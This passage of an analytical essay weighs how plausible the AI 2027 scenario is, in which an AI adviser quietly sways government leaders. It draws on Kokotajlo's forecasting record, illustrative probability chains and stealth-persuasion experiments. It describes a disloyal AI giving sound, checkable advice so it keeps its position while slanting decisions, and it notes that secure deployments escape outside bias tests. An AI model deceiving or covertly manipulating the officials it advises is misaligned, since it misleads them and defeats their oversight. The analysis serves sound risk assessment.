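| All five effect claims | 1 | 5 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| The four misses count as one | 1 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Without the claim about rules | 0 | 4 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Both changes | 0 | 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

Influence is also only one link, and the chances of the links have to be multiplied, like those of the chapters in the 2021 story. For example, using 2/7 for influence and invented numbers for everything else gives

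0.9 (ability) × 0.8 (consultation) × 2/7 (influence) × 0.5 (direction) × 0.5 (no correction) ≈ 0.05.

Setting influence at 0.17 gives a result of 3 percent, and setting it at 0.50 gives 9 percent. Even five links at 80 percent each multiply to only 33 percent.

Multiplying the links' probabilities as if they were independent can also make a scenario look less likely than it is. An adviser so good that ministers use it for hours a day is more likely to change their decisions and harder for them to check. If the last three links each had an 80 percent chance once leaders were using AI that heavily, the whole scenario would have about a 37 percent chance, seven times the first figure. All these figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that the 2021 record matters much less than the assumptions about how the links depend on each other.

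### Why leaders may be easier to capture than the public

Kokotajlo's record was strongest on capabilities. As he told Collier, his story moved from models that predict text to ones that write it, then reason in steps, then act as agents, and he got the rough timing of each change right. *AI 2027* depends on the same kind of forecast, since the main appeal of its AI adviser is that it is extremely good at its job.

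Capturing leaders also requires changing far fewer minds than mass propaganda, which has to reach millions of people who are mostly thinking about something else. The committee in *AI 2027* splits 6 to 4, so two changed votes would reverse its decision.

Leaders in these scenarios would also spend much longer with the AI than paid participants do in a typical persuasion experiment. The officials in *AI 2027* talk to Agent-5 for hours because it helps them, and they bring it the decisions it is trying to influence.

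Leaders may trust such an adviser willingly because its advice has worked before, but good advice is weak evidence of good intentions. What matters for judging loyalty is the ratio

chance of this advice from a loyal adviser / chance of this advice from a disloyal one.

A disloyal AI that wants to keep its position will give sound advice on everything its user can check, just as a loyal one would. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a thousand good recommendations should not make the user more confident of its loyalty, though most people would be very impressed by them.

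Leaders already follow advisers who have interests of their own, so an AI adviser would be taking over a familiar role. In *AI 2027*, the president drops the idea of nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, before AI advises anyone in government, because his advisers from the technology industry call the company a goose that lays golden eggs and oppose the move.

### Why the old mistakes may return

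Kokotajlo's least accurate political predictions were about how far people would change, and elite capture is also a prediction about that. Officials accepting nearly everything an AI recommends would be at least as large a change as the public absorbing the views of its platforms, and here the predicted change takes about a year.

Another commenter on Kastner's scenario pointed out that plenty of research shows media can nudge large groups, but there is little evidence that AI can get a particular person to do a particular thing. A chatbot that persuades a fifth of its listeners could change an election, but the two people it persuades on a committee of ten might well be members who already agreed with its position.

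Leaders also tend to have firmer opinions than most participants in experiments. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that argued about defence spending by appealing to people's values. The chatbots changed some participants' views, but people with strong opinions were more likely to resist or to move the other way. A defence minister probably has strong opinions about defence spending, but may have none on technical questions, such as how to secure a data centre, which matter a great deal to the advisers in these scenarios.

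Staff and political rivals are another obstacle to capturing a leader. Aides who lose influence to an AI have good reason to record its mistakes, and the opposition would want to show that the president takes orders from it. *AI 2027* weakens this check by having everyone consult the same AI, which requires one company to be well ahead. In early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, which is why *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* has three American contenders. If the president, the Senate and the opposition each use a different company's model, a slant in one of them is easier to spot.

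The 2021 story missed this channel, so we can't use Kokotajlo's record to judge how well he predicts the effects of AI advisers. The omission isn't evidence that advisers will be harmless. A detailed story can leave out the development that later seems most important, and *AI 2027* may have done so too. We can't yet tell from the AI Futures Project's grading of it, which covers only 2025, when nobody in the story takes political advice from an AI.

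### From a stealthy chatbot to a trusted adviser

Stealth persuasion had a tiny effect in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. That result seems less reassuring about leaders than about voters, because most of the reasons for it don't apply to an AI that advises a cabinet. A minister who asks an AI whether to sign a contract has raised the subject, wants a long answer and will read it carefully.

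The researchers' July trial is a closer comparison, because people in it did discuss the slanted subject. Its larger effect faded over the following weeks, but that would matter less with a minister, because any contract the minister had already signed would still be binding.

Trust might increase the effect. In the main experiment, stealth persuasion moved participants who trusted the service by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. The direction of the gap fits the scenarios, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and both effects are tiny.

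Other results suggest that manipulating a leader through a chatbot could be difficult. More exposure to the hidden arguments didn't make them more persuasive, so we can't assume that a hundred times the exposure would have a hundred times the effect. Pushing harder also risks putting users off. When the researchers had the chatbot argue openly in reply to the same opening messages, a model that predicts which answers users prefer gave the replies lower scores. Velez and colleagues also point out that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably among the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change. Ministers are more engaged than most such people, so their views are likely to be even harder to change.

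Outsiders can check a public chatbot for a slant by asking it the same questions over time. But the officials in *AI 2027* discuss secrets with Agent-5, so they use special copies on secure computers, where no newspaper or university could run such a test. A government would have to test its AI adviser itself, using people who don't rely on that adviser for help.

The near-null result therefore suggests mainly that secret instructions have little effect while users are busy with something else. It is a poor estimate of what a trusted adviser could do. Nobody has measured what happens when the user is an official, the subject is the official's own decision and the advice is usually excellent.

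### More transitions to cross

When Collier asked how much the success of the 2021 story should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the sequel was easier to write in one way, because it looks fewer years ahead. But it covers more technological transitions, including large organisations of AI agents, models that never stop learning, completely new designs, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. He thought these transitions should generally make prediction harder.

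The adviser chapters come late in that sequence. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as substantially better grounded than the rest, which relies less on extending known trends. It also says that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so developments that take 12 months in the story could take anywhere from about 10 weeks to 5 years. Governments would have several elections and many scandals to learn how to handle AI advisers at the slow end of that range, but most officials would barely have begun to use one at the fast end.

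Kokotajlo suggested that readers who find the sequel too strange compare it with how strange the 2021 story would have seemed in 2021. This comparison helps his case on technology, where some predictions that sounded like science fiction came true. It helps the chapters about captured officials much less, because the strangest political claims in the 2021 story were also the least accurate.
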